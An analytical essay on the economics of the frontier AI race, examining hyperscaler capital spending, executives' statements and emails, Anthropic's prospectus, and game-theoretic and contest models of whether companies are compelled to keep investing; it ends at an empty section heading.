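# Must AI Companies Keep Racing? Commercial Rivalry, Expected Returns and Competition Between the United States and China

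## The companies, the spending and the question

The AI race is the competition among a small number of companies to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best systems at any given time are called frontier models, and the companies that train them are called frontier companies. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and they compete with a group of Chinese developers. Staying at the frontier is expensive because training and running the models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, buildings to house them and electricity to power them. Five American technology companies bear most of that cost. In 2026 they expect to spend well over 700 billion dollars on equipment and buildings, most of it for AI.

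People disagree about why AI companies keep racing. Some executives say that their rivals leave them no choice. Others say that they expect their spending to be profitable. Some politicians and company heads say that rivalry with China obliges American companies to keep going. Critics reply that the race is a choice, even though it is presented as a necessity. The reason affects whether anyone can slow the race down. A company that races only because others do might welcome a limit that bound everybody, but one that races for profit would probably fight it.

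### Who competes, and who pays

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are young companies that sell little besides their models. Google and Meta, by contrast, make most of their money from advertising. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned 82 billion of its 127.6 billion dollars in revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. By its own account, Meta came late to the frontier. In its October results, Meta (2026) quoted its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, calling the new Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and his rocket company SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026.

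The companies that own the data centres only partly overlap with this group. A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centres at the largest scale, and the five relevant here are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Alphabet and Meta build data centres for their own models, and Alphabet also builds them for outside customers. Amazon and Microsoft train some models of their own, but they matter in the race mainly because of the frontier companies they host and partly own. Oracle, long a database company, now builds data centres for others.

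Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit arm, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft in turn gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, and OpenAI has spread its orders across many suppliers. Oracle is building a very large data centre in Texas, called Stargate, with OpenAI and others, according to CNA's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026). An analyst quoted in NDTV Profit's *Oracle Falls After Data Center Costs Overshadow AI Growth* (2026) described OpenAI as Oracle's most important customer.

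Anthropic has two large backers who compete with each other. Amazon had committed 8 billion dollars to it by November 2024, and Google owns a stake as well. Anthropic is also one of Google's largest cloud customers and has committed to using up to a million of Google's AI chips, as TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026) reported. From Amazon it has ordered computing power on a similar scale. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a working paper that draws on company filings, list commitments to Amazon's Trainium chips of five gigawatts from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, with deliveries starting to climb in 2027. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

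So Google sells chips to a company whose product competes with its own Gemini models, and it gains if that company does well. Alphabet also owns part of SpaceX, and through it part of xAI. Holdings like these partly protect a hyperscaler if its own models fall behind, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable protection.

Suppliers also depend on the AI companies. Oracle reported 638 billion dollars of contracted future revenue in June and 664 billion in September, and much of the June total depended on OpenAI. If OpenAI decided to train fewer or smaller models, Oracle might be left with half-built data centres and the debt that paid for them. One company's decision to slow down therefore also affects its suppliers' and shareholders' money, so they can be expected to have views on it.

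China's main AI developers are a mixed group. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Alibaba trains the Qwen models and runs a large cloud business, which makes it somewhat like Google. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent train models for their own consumer services. The phone maker Xiaomi has also begun training models. Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) began as start-ups. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. All of these companies are subject to American export controls on advanced chips, which the US government has tightened and loosened several times.

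### The spending

The usual measure of the race is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, data centres and power supply. Wachter and Wachter compiled capex figures for the five hyperscalers in June 2026. The last column below updates their 2026 forecast with what the companies had reported by the end of October. All figures are in billions of dollars.

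| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) | 2026 (as of October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | about 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 56 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | about 776–796 |

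Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, rose by half in 2024 and by another 69% in 2025, and is on course to double in 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the 2026 forecasts of the four largest spenders and got 720 to 740 billion dollars, not counting Oracle. The four had spent more than 515 billion of that by the end of September, including over 210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

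Microsoft made the only cut in the autumn, from 175 to 170 billion, but this is weak evidence that it wants to spend less. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers and added that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

The figures in the table are rough. Microsoft's figures up to 2025 are for fiscal years that end in June, but its latest forecast is for the calendar year 2026, so the increase from 65 billion to 170 billion covers eighteen months and overstates the annual growth. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's 220 billion includes spending on robots and satellites. It also gives 128 billion for 2025, while Wachter and Wachter give 132 billion.

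Oracle's 56 billion is its actual spending in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, against a target of 50 billion. Its spending then sped up to 28.5 billion between June and August, though customers had prepaid about 11.4 billion of that, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. Oracle plans to spend 90 to 95 billion in the full fiscal year that began in June, and expects customers to cover 20 to 25 billion of it.

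Not all of this spending is on AI, either. Most of the 155 billion spent in 2022 went on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, so the increase since then is probably a better measure of the cost of the race than the total. But the table also leaves out xAI and four smaller data-centre companies (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda), which together spent about 38 billion in 2025 by Wachter and Wachter's count.

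OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in the table because they mostly rent their computing power, so their demand shows up in other companies' capital expenditure. Part of Amazon's spending therefore fills orders from frontier companies, and Amazon could have sound reasons to fill them even if it did not want to win any race itself.

The five companies' capex grew from 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 to a forecast 2.4% in 2026. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5%. Wachter and Wachter warn that the comparison is approximate because the companies' figures are worldwide, while GDP covers only the US. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) looked at ten years of data on more than 500 large American companies and found that the well-known surge in technology spending came from fewer than half a dozen of them over two years.

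The companies used to pay for all this out of their profits, but they are nearing the point where they no longer can. Free cash flow is what a business has left after its running costs and capex. For Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined, it fell from 209 billion dollars to about 62 billion in the twelve months to September, according to Fitzgerald, and in the latest quarter it was negative for all of them except Microsoft. Alphabet sold 28.7 billion dollars of bonds and 12.4 billion of new shares in that quarter. Oracle raised 43 billion in debt during its last fiscal year.

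Much of the future spending is already under contract. At the end of September, Alphabet alone reported 924 billion dollars of purchase commitments, which include energy and inventory, plus 152 billion of leases yet to begin and other obligations. A company that decided to cut back now would still be paying for some years.

No company has published a formal figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Wachter and Wachter estimate from contracts and capacity targets that the five companies will spend 1,090 billion dollars.

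### Three meanings of "required"

These numbers are consistent with all four views. A company might spend this much because it felt it had no choice or because it saw AI as the best investment it would ever make. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, suggested both reasons in one answer to an analyst in October. He called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, then said that it would be more convenient to spread the cost over 25 years but "that's not the world that we live in". He did not say whether the pressure to spend faster came from customers or competitors.

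When people say that a company is required to race, they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that a company that stops will fail. This is more plausible for some companies than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to support them. Alphabet does, although growth in its search revenue slowed from 17% to 12% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Chittum reports that investors fear AI is taking business away from search. The relevant evidence is whether companies that fell behind or left the frontier later closed, sold themselves to a competitor, or carried on with a smaller and duller business.

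A weaker claim is that stopping would be less profitable than continuing, given what the company's rivals are doing. In game theory, racing is then the company's best response. This could be true even if the company would be in no danger if it stopped and would only make less money. Evidence for the claim would be an estimate of the company's profits with and without a frontier model, holding its rivals' pace fixed, or signs that it changes its plans when they change theirs.

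The third claim is that a company does better by continuing whatever its rivals do, even if they all stopped, which would make racing a dominant strategy. This is the hardest of the three claims to test, because rivals seldom stop. One can look at how companies behave when a competitor pauses or delays a model, and at whether they would accept a speed limit that bound all of them. Unmet demand of the kind Hood described is also some evidence for the claim, because it gives a company a reason to build whether or not its rivals do. But some of that demand comes from frontier companies, which may want the capacity because they are racing.

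If racing is dominant, meaning it is a company's best choice whatever its rivals do, then it is also the best reply to rivals who race. But racing can be the best reply to rivals who race without being dominant. It can also be necessary for survival without being dominant, since a company that would go under if it stopped alone might be willing to stop if everyone else did. An executive who says "we have to" may therefore have proved that racing is necessary for survival, or that it is the best reply to rivals who race, without proving that it is dominant. Whether an agreement to slow down could hold on trust alone depends on whether racing is dominant.

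### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Two small games make the difference precise. Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each must decide whether to slow down or race without knowing what the other will choose. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they bear the full cost and risk of the race and neither gains on the other. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the company that races gets T.

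| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets T |
| **A races** | A gets T, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose T is 4. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is therefore dominant for A, and by symmetry for B. Both race and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down achieves nothing, since each company gains by breaking it even when certain that the other will keep it. Only something that changes the payoffs can help, such as a penalty for racing, or repeated play in which each company can see whether the other raced last time and punish it for doing so.

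Now let T be 2, perhaps because a lone racer takes on dangers that offset part of its lead. A still does better to race if B races, but if B slows, A now does better to slow too (3 against 2). This is the assurance game, which has two stable outcomes, both slowing and both racing. Which one occurs depends on what each company believes about the other.

Suppose A thinks B will slow with probability *p*. Slowing then earns A an average of 3*p*, and racing earns it T*p* + (1 − *p*). For any T below 3, slowing is better when *p* exceeds 1/(4 − T), which is one half when T is 2. When T is 4, racing earns 1 more than slowing at every value of *p*, so no amount of trust in B makes slowing better. When T is 2.9, *p* must exceed about 91%, so the assurance game would in practice look a lot like a prisoner's dilemma.

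Trust is harder to establish when there are more competitors. Suppose a company has five rivals, restraint pays only if all of them keep to it, and each independently does so with probability 0.9. The chance that all five slow is about 59%, just enough when T is 2. If the companies trust each other slightly less and the probability for each rival drops to 0.85, the chance falls to 44% and the company races, even though no one has become greedier.

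In both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, companies race when they expect their rivals to race. The fact that they are all racing therefore cannot show which game they are in, and this is the main obstacle to inferring their motives from the capex table. Telling the games apart would require a case in which rivals credibly slowed, or were about to. The remedies also differ. Reliable inspection might be enough in the assurance game, because it supplies the missing trust, while in the prisoner's dilemma inspectors would also need some way to punish companies that kept racing.

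The table treats speed as a yes-or-no choice, whereas in models of contests a company's odds of winning rise with its spending relative to its rivals'. It doesn't specify whether the 0 for a company that slows alone means bankruptcy or a bad year, and the survival question depends on which it is. It also assumes that the companies would rather all slow than all race. If they expect AI to pay so well that racing together is worth 5 to each of them, and racing alone no less, then racing is dominant and the companies face no dilemma, though everyone else might.

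The security dilemma is a close relative of these games that arises between states. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, so they arm in response, and the first state may end up worse off than before. This can happen even if no state wants a war, as long as none can rule out that another does, now or under some later government. Jervis argued that how severe the problem is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether an observer can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. States can protect themselves without frightening their neighbours where defence is easier and looks different from attack, but where attack is easier and the two look the same, even states that are content with what they have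 will tend to arm against each other. Frontier models seem to make attack and defence hard to tell apart, since a model that finds flaws in software is equally useful for repairing them and for breaking in. It is much less clear whether they favour the attacker.

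## The view that rivals leave a company no choice

The heads of the largest AI companies have said openly that they may be spending too much, but that they continue because spending too little would be a worse mistake. People who think rivals leave a company no choice start from this comparison, and they can support it with public statements, private emails and a share prospectus.

### What executives have said

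In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", as NBC DFW reported. He added that Alphabet could use any excess equipment elsewhere in the company. The same week Mark Zuckerberg said there was a meaningful chance that many companies were overbuilding, but he called their decisions rational because a company that fell behind would be "out of position" for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

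Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk, as Lazarus reported in *It’s not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (2025). He gave the example of a company that builds its data centres on the assumption that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms human intelligence, will take five years when it is possible in three.

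This is an insurance calculation. Suppose Meta wastes $200 billion by building early if superintelligence comes late, and loses an amount L by being unprepared if it comes early. If the chance of an early arrival is 20%, building early is the better bet when 0.2 × L is more than 0.8 × $200 billion, which means L has to exceed $800 billion. If the chance is 50%, L only has to exceed $200 billion. L is larger if a rival such as Google is ready, because customers who would otherwise have waited for Meta may leave and never come back.

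Neither Zuckerberg nor Pichai said that his company would fail if it stopped racing. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta's survival doesn't depend on AI, and said it was an open question how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep raising money. So he was claiming that racing is Meta's best response to its rivals, which is a weaker claim than that Meta must race to survive. Pichai's remark is even weaker evidence that rivals leave a company no choice, since a company with no competitors could also regret having too few data centres to serve its customers.

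Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, a discussion document from the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, states the view in a much stronger form. He argues that heavy investment is the "dominant choice" for any large firm because falling behind would be existential, while overinvesting costs only money. But a company can only fall behind if somebody else moves ahead. The danger of falling behind is therefore a reason to race when rivals race, but not if they all stopped, so it doesn't make racing dominant. Goswami also notes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for AI out of diversified, profitable businesses and don't face the same financial danger as the frontier start-ups. The harm he describes for those four is the loss of a strong position in an important market.

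### Two private emails

Executives who talk to investors have a reason to make their spending sound unavoidable. Private emails can be better evidence, and two important ones have become public through lawsuits.

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the project became OpenAI. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message, and The Tech Emails Files lists it among the documents from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman.

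Altman had no AI company to protect at the time, so the email gives a reason to enter a race rather than a reason to keep racing for commercial survival. The whole argument depends on the belief that nobody can stop AI. That belief is partly self-fulfilling, because everyone who acts on it becomes another developer someone would have to stop. Altman was also writing to a rich man whose help he wanted, which is a reason not to assume he was being fully candid.

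Google's spending then helped set the size of the new organisation. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise 100 million dollars, according to emails that Fortune (2024) reported. Musk wanted to announce a billion, to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He later wrote that the work needed billions a year immediately "or forget it". OpenAI published these emails during its dispute with Musk and chose which ones to release.

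The second email is more revealing about an established company. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent it to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019. It became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, according to Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*. In the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" while AI laboratories were competing at games, but changed his mind when they applied the same infrastructure to language. He looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models, and got "very, very worried".

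His main example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Although Microsoft had the template for the model, it needed about six months to train it because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put the model into its products and start on larger ones. Scott could see the results in Google Search, where a measure of how well it answered questions had jumped by 10 percentage points, and in Gmail, where auto-complete was getting "scarily good". He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

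Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, the same day. Confino (2024) credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI, and the company put its first billion dollars into OpenAI that summer. But Nadella's covering note called it a very good email that explained "why I want us to do this", which sounds as if he had already decided and welcomed the argument. The court released the email with most of its text blacked out, so Scott may have given other reasons, including commercial ones.

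Still, this is good evidence that a rival's progress influenced investment. It's less clear that Microsoft was in danger, since Scott's worry in the readable parts concerns search, email and the skills of the company's engineers. Microsoft could have gone on selling Windows and Office with a worse auto-complete. It chose to fund OpenAI, which Altman had founded to get ahead of Google. OpenAI later became a serious rival to Google, so these responses to competition gave Google new competition to respond to.

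### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the risks to its business, and can be sued if it hides them. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares in November, raising $81 billion, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially in June and had set no listing date by early December, so its risk factors aren't public.

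In a passage quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's IPO filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). On his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have its models build their successors, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow down alone, and that any pacing of AI progress has to cover the whole industry.

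If that paraphrase is fair, Anthropic comes much closer than Meta or Alphabet to claiming that it must race to survive. But Anthropic also describes the plan it says it needs as dangerous. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns in the filing that flaws could pass from one generation of models to the next and that new models could arrive faster than it can evaluate them.

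Risk factors, however, are weak evidence of how likely a risk is. Lawyers list whatever could go wrong, because a company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk but rarely for including too many. Almost any technology company's prospectus would say that the business could suffer if it fell behind. The claim about closing the loop is more specific, but it also attracts investors.

The filing also rules out ordinary shareholders as a source of pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Ordinary shareholders would therefore have no easy way to make Anthropic go faster, so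 if it has to race, the pressure comes from customers, suppliers and competitors.

### How a rival's lead could do lasting harm

A lead of a few months matters only if rivals would find it hard to close later. People who think racing is necessary give four reasons why they might.

The simplest argument for this view is that the inputs are scarce. Chips, power, land and skilled staff go to whoever commits first, and a company that waits may find none left. In Northern Virginia, the largest American market for data centres, less than 1% of rentable space was vacant in 2024, according to Goswami. Meta offered researchers pay packages worth millions of dollars when it set up its superintelligence laboratory. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least 417 billion dollars to rent chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate it earned in the first half of 2026.

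But a latecomer can sometimes get computing power by paying more. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic arranged to rent capacity from SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, for up to 120.5 billion dollars. It expected to have all of the capacity by December and to pay about 3.1 billion dollars a month from then on, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Scarcity made the capacity expensive, but a frontier company could still get an enormous amount of it within months from a direct rival.

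Recent evidence points against a second reason, which is that customers may stay with the leader to avoid the trouble of switching software they have built around its model. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by its filing came from models less than six months old, and none of the main suppliers has kept the lead for long, according to Yeni Şafak. On the developer platform Vercel, open models went from 13% of text traffic in April 2026 to more than half in August, though Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about 50 billion dollars from September to November, around 20% below its own target. The Wall Street Journal, as reported by NTV, attributed this largely to a cool reception for OpenAI's newest model.

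When customers switch models quickly, a company that stops releasing new ones loses sales, because most of its sales come from models that it will have to replace within months. Fast switching also makes a lost lead easier to recover, since customers who left can return when the company releases a better model. Such a company has good reason to keep releasing models, but less reason to think that one slow year would put it out of business.

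The third reason applies mainly to the older companies, which may lose a business they already have. People who ask a chatbot a question don't need a search engine, and a company that rents its AI from one cloud provider may move the rest of its computing there too. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) why this threat can make an established company outspend a newcomer. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but it and a newcomer would earn 30 each if they competed. The newcomer gains 30 by getting in, so it will pay up to 30 for the new technology. The monopolist loses 70 if the newcomer gets in, so it will pay up to 70 to keep the newcomer out. The monopolist is willing to pay more even if it has no better use for the technology than the newcomer does.

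The fourth reason is the one behind Anthropic's plan to close the loop. If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best model also has the best help in building the next one, and its lead may grow. Whether it does depends on how one measures the lead. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is about 1.7 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. The follower is still three months behind in both cases. Its delay grows only if the leader also gets something the follower will never have, such as more chips bought with its extra revenue or a model it keeps to itself.

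An eightfold gap could still be decisive in business or war, even if it lasted only three months. Imitation helps rivals close such a gap. Open models trail closed ones by only about four months, according to an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI cited by Yeni Şafak. But if AI greatly sped up research, even that short delay could become a large difference in capability.

### A company with no rivals

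David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, suggested a way to separate the effect of rivals from the effect of optimism. In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, published in July 2024, he asked readers how fast they would build if AI were certain to be as important as the internet and they controlled the only AI company in the world.

Cahn argues that without competition, companies would take their time. They would wait for some revenue and see how liquid cooling performed before using it everywhere. They would put power stations in the right places and build data centres near fibre-optic cables. They wouldn't commit to several years of construction at once, because chips and models keep changing and the buildings would have to change too. He reports that some industry experts think nobody will ever train a frontier model twice in the same data centre, because the chips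 will be out of date by then. On this account, companies want to build a great deal because they are optimistic, and competition makes them want to do it now.

Cahn describes Microsoft, Amazon and Google as caught in a "cycle of competitive escalation", in which each increase by one gives the others a motive to match it. Smaller companies feel more pressure because the giants may buy up the land, generators and cooling systems. He also thinks overbuilding may be rational as a defence, because it keeps out anyone who couldn't survive a large write-off. He took Pichai's and Zuckerberg's remarks later that month as confirmation.

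The thought experiment makes it plausible that rivals change the pace, but it doesn't show that the faster pace is too fast, because a monopolist builds slowly in most industries. If a town's only baker has queues every morning, a second baker opening wouldn't mean the town had too many ovens. Conditions have also changed since 2024, when the worry was that the data centres would stand empty. Microsoft now has more demand than it can supply, and even a sole supplier might build quickly if customers were waiting, though it might just raise its prices.

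Sequoia also stands to gain from overbuilding because it invests in start-ups. Cahn points out that overbuilding amounts to a subsidy for start-ups, since it should make AI cheaper for them to use, and he is relaxed about the waste partly because other people are paying for it.

### A contest with numbers

Economists call a competition a contest when everyone pays their own costs, win or lose. A small example shows how a contest can push spending up, and when it stops doing so.

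Suppose three firms compete for a prize of 900, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If a firm spends *x* and its two rivals together spend *R*, its expected profit is 900*x*/(*x* + *R*) − *x*. This is largest when *x* = √(900*R*) − *R*. If the two rivals spend 200 each, *R* is 400, and the firm's most profitable spending is 600 − 400 = 200. So all three spending 200 is an equilibrium, meaning that no firm can do better by changing its spending alone. Each firm then has a one-in-three chance of winning 900, so its expected profit is 300 − 200 = 100.

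| Spending by the three firms | Expected profit of the first firm | Expected profit of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 224, 100, 100 | 251 | 112 |
| 100, 200, 200 | 80 | 160 |

If all three firms halved their spending to 100, their chances would stay the same and each would net 200 instead of 100. But then one of them could raise its spending to about 224 and net about 251. If the only choices were 100 and 200, spending 200 would pay more whatever the other two did, so the firms would be in a three-way prisoner's dilemma.

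The last row matters most for the claim that a company has no choice. A firm that halves its spending alone still nets 80, only 20 less than before. Racing is its best reply, so executives could truthfully say that they would do worse by slowing down, even if the difference was quite small.

The example doesn't fully support Cahn's cycle of escalation either. If both rivals raised their spending from 200 to 300, the firm's best reply under the formula would be to cut its own to about 135, because extra spending buys less when the others have already spent so much. If each rival spent 450, the firm would do best to leave. Matching would be the right response only if some other factor applied, such as scarce power that won't be for sale next year.

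A small advantage in spending can also make a larger difference to the odds. Suppose each firm's chance depends on its spending raised to the power 1.5. A firm that spends twice as much as a rival is then 2.8 times as likely to win, instead of twice as likely. In equilibrium each firm now spends 300. Its one-in-three chance of winning is still worth 300, so it nets nothing, and the three firms together spend the whole value of the prize. If one firm alone halved its spending, it would lose about 15.

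In this version, a firm nets nothing whether it races or quits, so it loses nothing by leaving. If the contest were any sharper, three firms that all stayed in would lose money, and at least one would do better to quit. A sharper contest therefore forces a firm to race only if it would lose an existing business by quitting.

Suppose each firm has an older business worth 250, which it keeps if it stays in the race and loses if it quits. Each firm then races to keep the 250, even though the race itself earns no profit. This holds only if staying in the race is enough to protect the older business. If only the winner kept its business, the firms would in effect be competing for a prize of 1,150. Each would spend about 383 to win an average of 383, so racing would again be no better than quitting.

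Google's position may well be like the first case, since people could keep using its search engine even if its model were only second or third best. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business, but they now have billions of dollars of AI revenue to lose. They also have contracts for computing power. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars under such contracts would still have to pay if it quit, unless it could transfer the capacity to someone else. The company chose to sign them, but they still put real pressure on it to continue.

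The example unrealistically fixes the prize at 900 however much the firms spend, so every unit of spending is wasted from their joint point of view. Real data centres do useful work, and building more of them may make the prize larger. The example also leaves out any harm to people outside the contest, which models with a shared danger of catastrophe include.

### The Bank for International Settlements model

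*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by the economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, applies this kind of reasoning to the AI industry. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published it in July, though its views aren't officially the bank's. In the paper's model, investment creates value as well as moving it between firms, so there is an efficient level of investment. The paper estimates how far the race pushes investment beyond that level.

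Firms in the model compete for a few dominant positions. When one firm invests more, it gains partly from the new value the technology creates and partly by taking share from its rivals. Each firm counts both gains, although the second adds nothing to the total, so they all invest more than is best for society.

Timing makes things worse. Firms build before they know how productive AI will turn out to be, because committing early gives them a head start. They also borrow to build. Suppose a firm borrows 60 to help buy chips for 100. If its revenue disappoints, it can still repay its lenders by selling the chips for at least 60. But the chips are specialised, so the natural buyers are other AI companies, which are short of money at the same time. If everyone sells and the price falls to 40, the firm can't repay its lenders. Economists call this a fire sale, and in the model the losses from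 it grow with the amount of debt.

Circular financing adds another weakness. In September 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would invest up to 100 billion dollars in OpenAI, which committed to buying millions of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia", according to Goswami. Arrangements like this let the customer build sooner, but if the customer fails, the supplier loses both its sales and its investment. In the paper's network analysis, the failure of a single firm can spread to others through such links, especially where the network is concentrated.

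Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's numbers using company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline, which he describes as conservative, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. They invest about three times the efficient amount when demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra customers. This is probably because extra capacity then does little except push prices down, while each firm can still gain by taking customers from the others. The five largest spenders plan to spend about 780 billion dollars in 2026. If these ratios applied to that whole sum, the efficient amount would be about 520 billion dollars in the baseline and 260 billion with less elastic demand.

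That range is wide because it depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which nobody can yet measure well. The price of AI text processing has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar, and usage has grown enormously. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, told Yeni Şafak that even another 90% cut wouldn't shrink total spending as long as usage kept growing at its current pace. This suggests that demand is elastic, which favors the lower estimate, though usage would probably have grown a good deal without price cuts because the models also got better.

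The more basic assumption is that a few firms will take most of the profit. If five or six companies could all do well, each would have less to gain by getting ahead, and there would be less over-investment. The BIS's annual report, published in June, made a similar argument with a contest model. Fortune (2026) describes the driving force in that argument as a perception that only a handful of companies will dominate. Companies that believed this would spend just as much if they were mistaken, but they would be under less pressure than they felt, since a company that came fourth could still have a decent business.

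The model also can't be used to show whether the companies are reacting to one another, because it assumes that each firm makes its best reply to the rest. Firms that invest 1.5 times the efficient amount don't necessarily lose money, because the efficient amount is what is best for society as a whole. In the worked contest, each firm nets 100 even though all the spending is wasteful.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) differ somewhat in how worried they are. In *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees expected AI companies to rely more on debt but thought the risks to the wider economy appeared moderate. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that the boom can last only if AI greatly improves productivity, and that a larger boom ends in a deeper bust.

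### Patent races and the company that gives up

The BIS paper, *The AI investment race*, builds on older research about races to invent something first. It cites Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), in which each firm pays for research at the start, more spending tends to bring the discovery forward, and the first firm to succeed takes everything. Loury found that firms spend more than is best for society, because each ignores that its success makes the others' research worthless. He also found that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, though the discovery still tends to come sooner. Similarly, in the contest above, having six firms instead of three would reduce each firm's spending from 200 to 125 but raise the total from 600 to 750.

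In later models, firms can see who is ahead and respond, and some of the results count against the idea that everyone has to keep racing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole, models a race in which the leader can always respond in time to stay in front. A firm that is even slightly behind then gives up, because it would pay for the research and still lose, and the leader can slow down. If the follower has a chance to jump ahead before the leader can react, both keep going. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers added luck to each step and found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try hardest when they are close together.

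Frontier AI looks more like the close race. The lead changes hands often, and a new model can put a trailing company back in front, so these theories predict that companies near the front will spend heavily. They also predict that a company far behind will save its money unless it would lose something else by leaving. In these models, such a company has the best reason to stop, even though it may say that it has no choice but to catch up.

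## The view that companies spend because they expect it to pay

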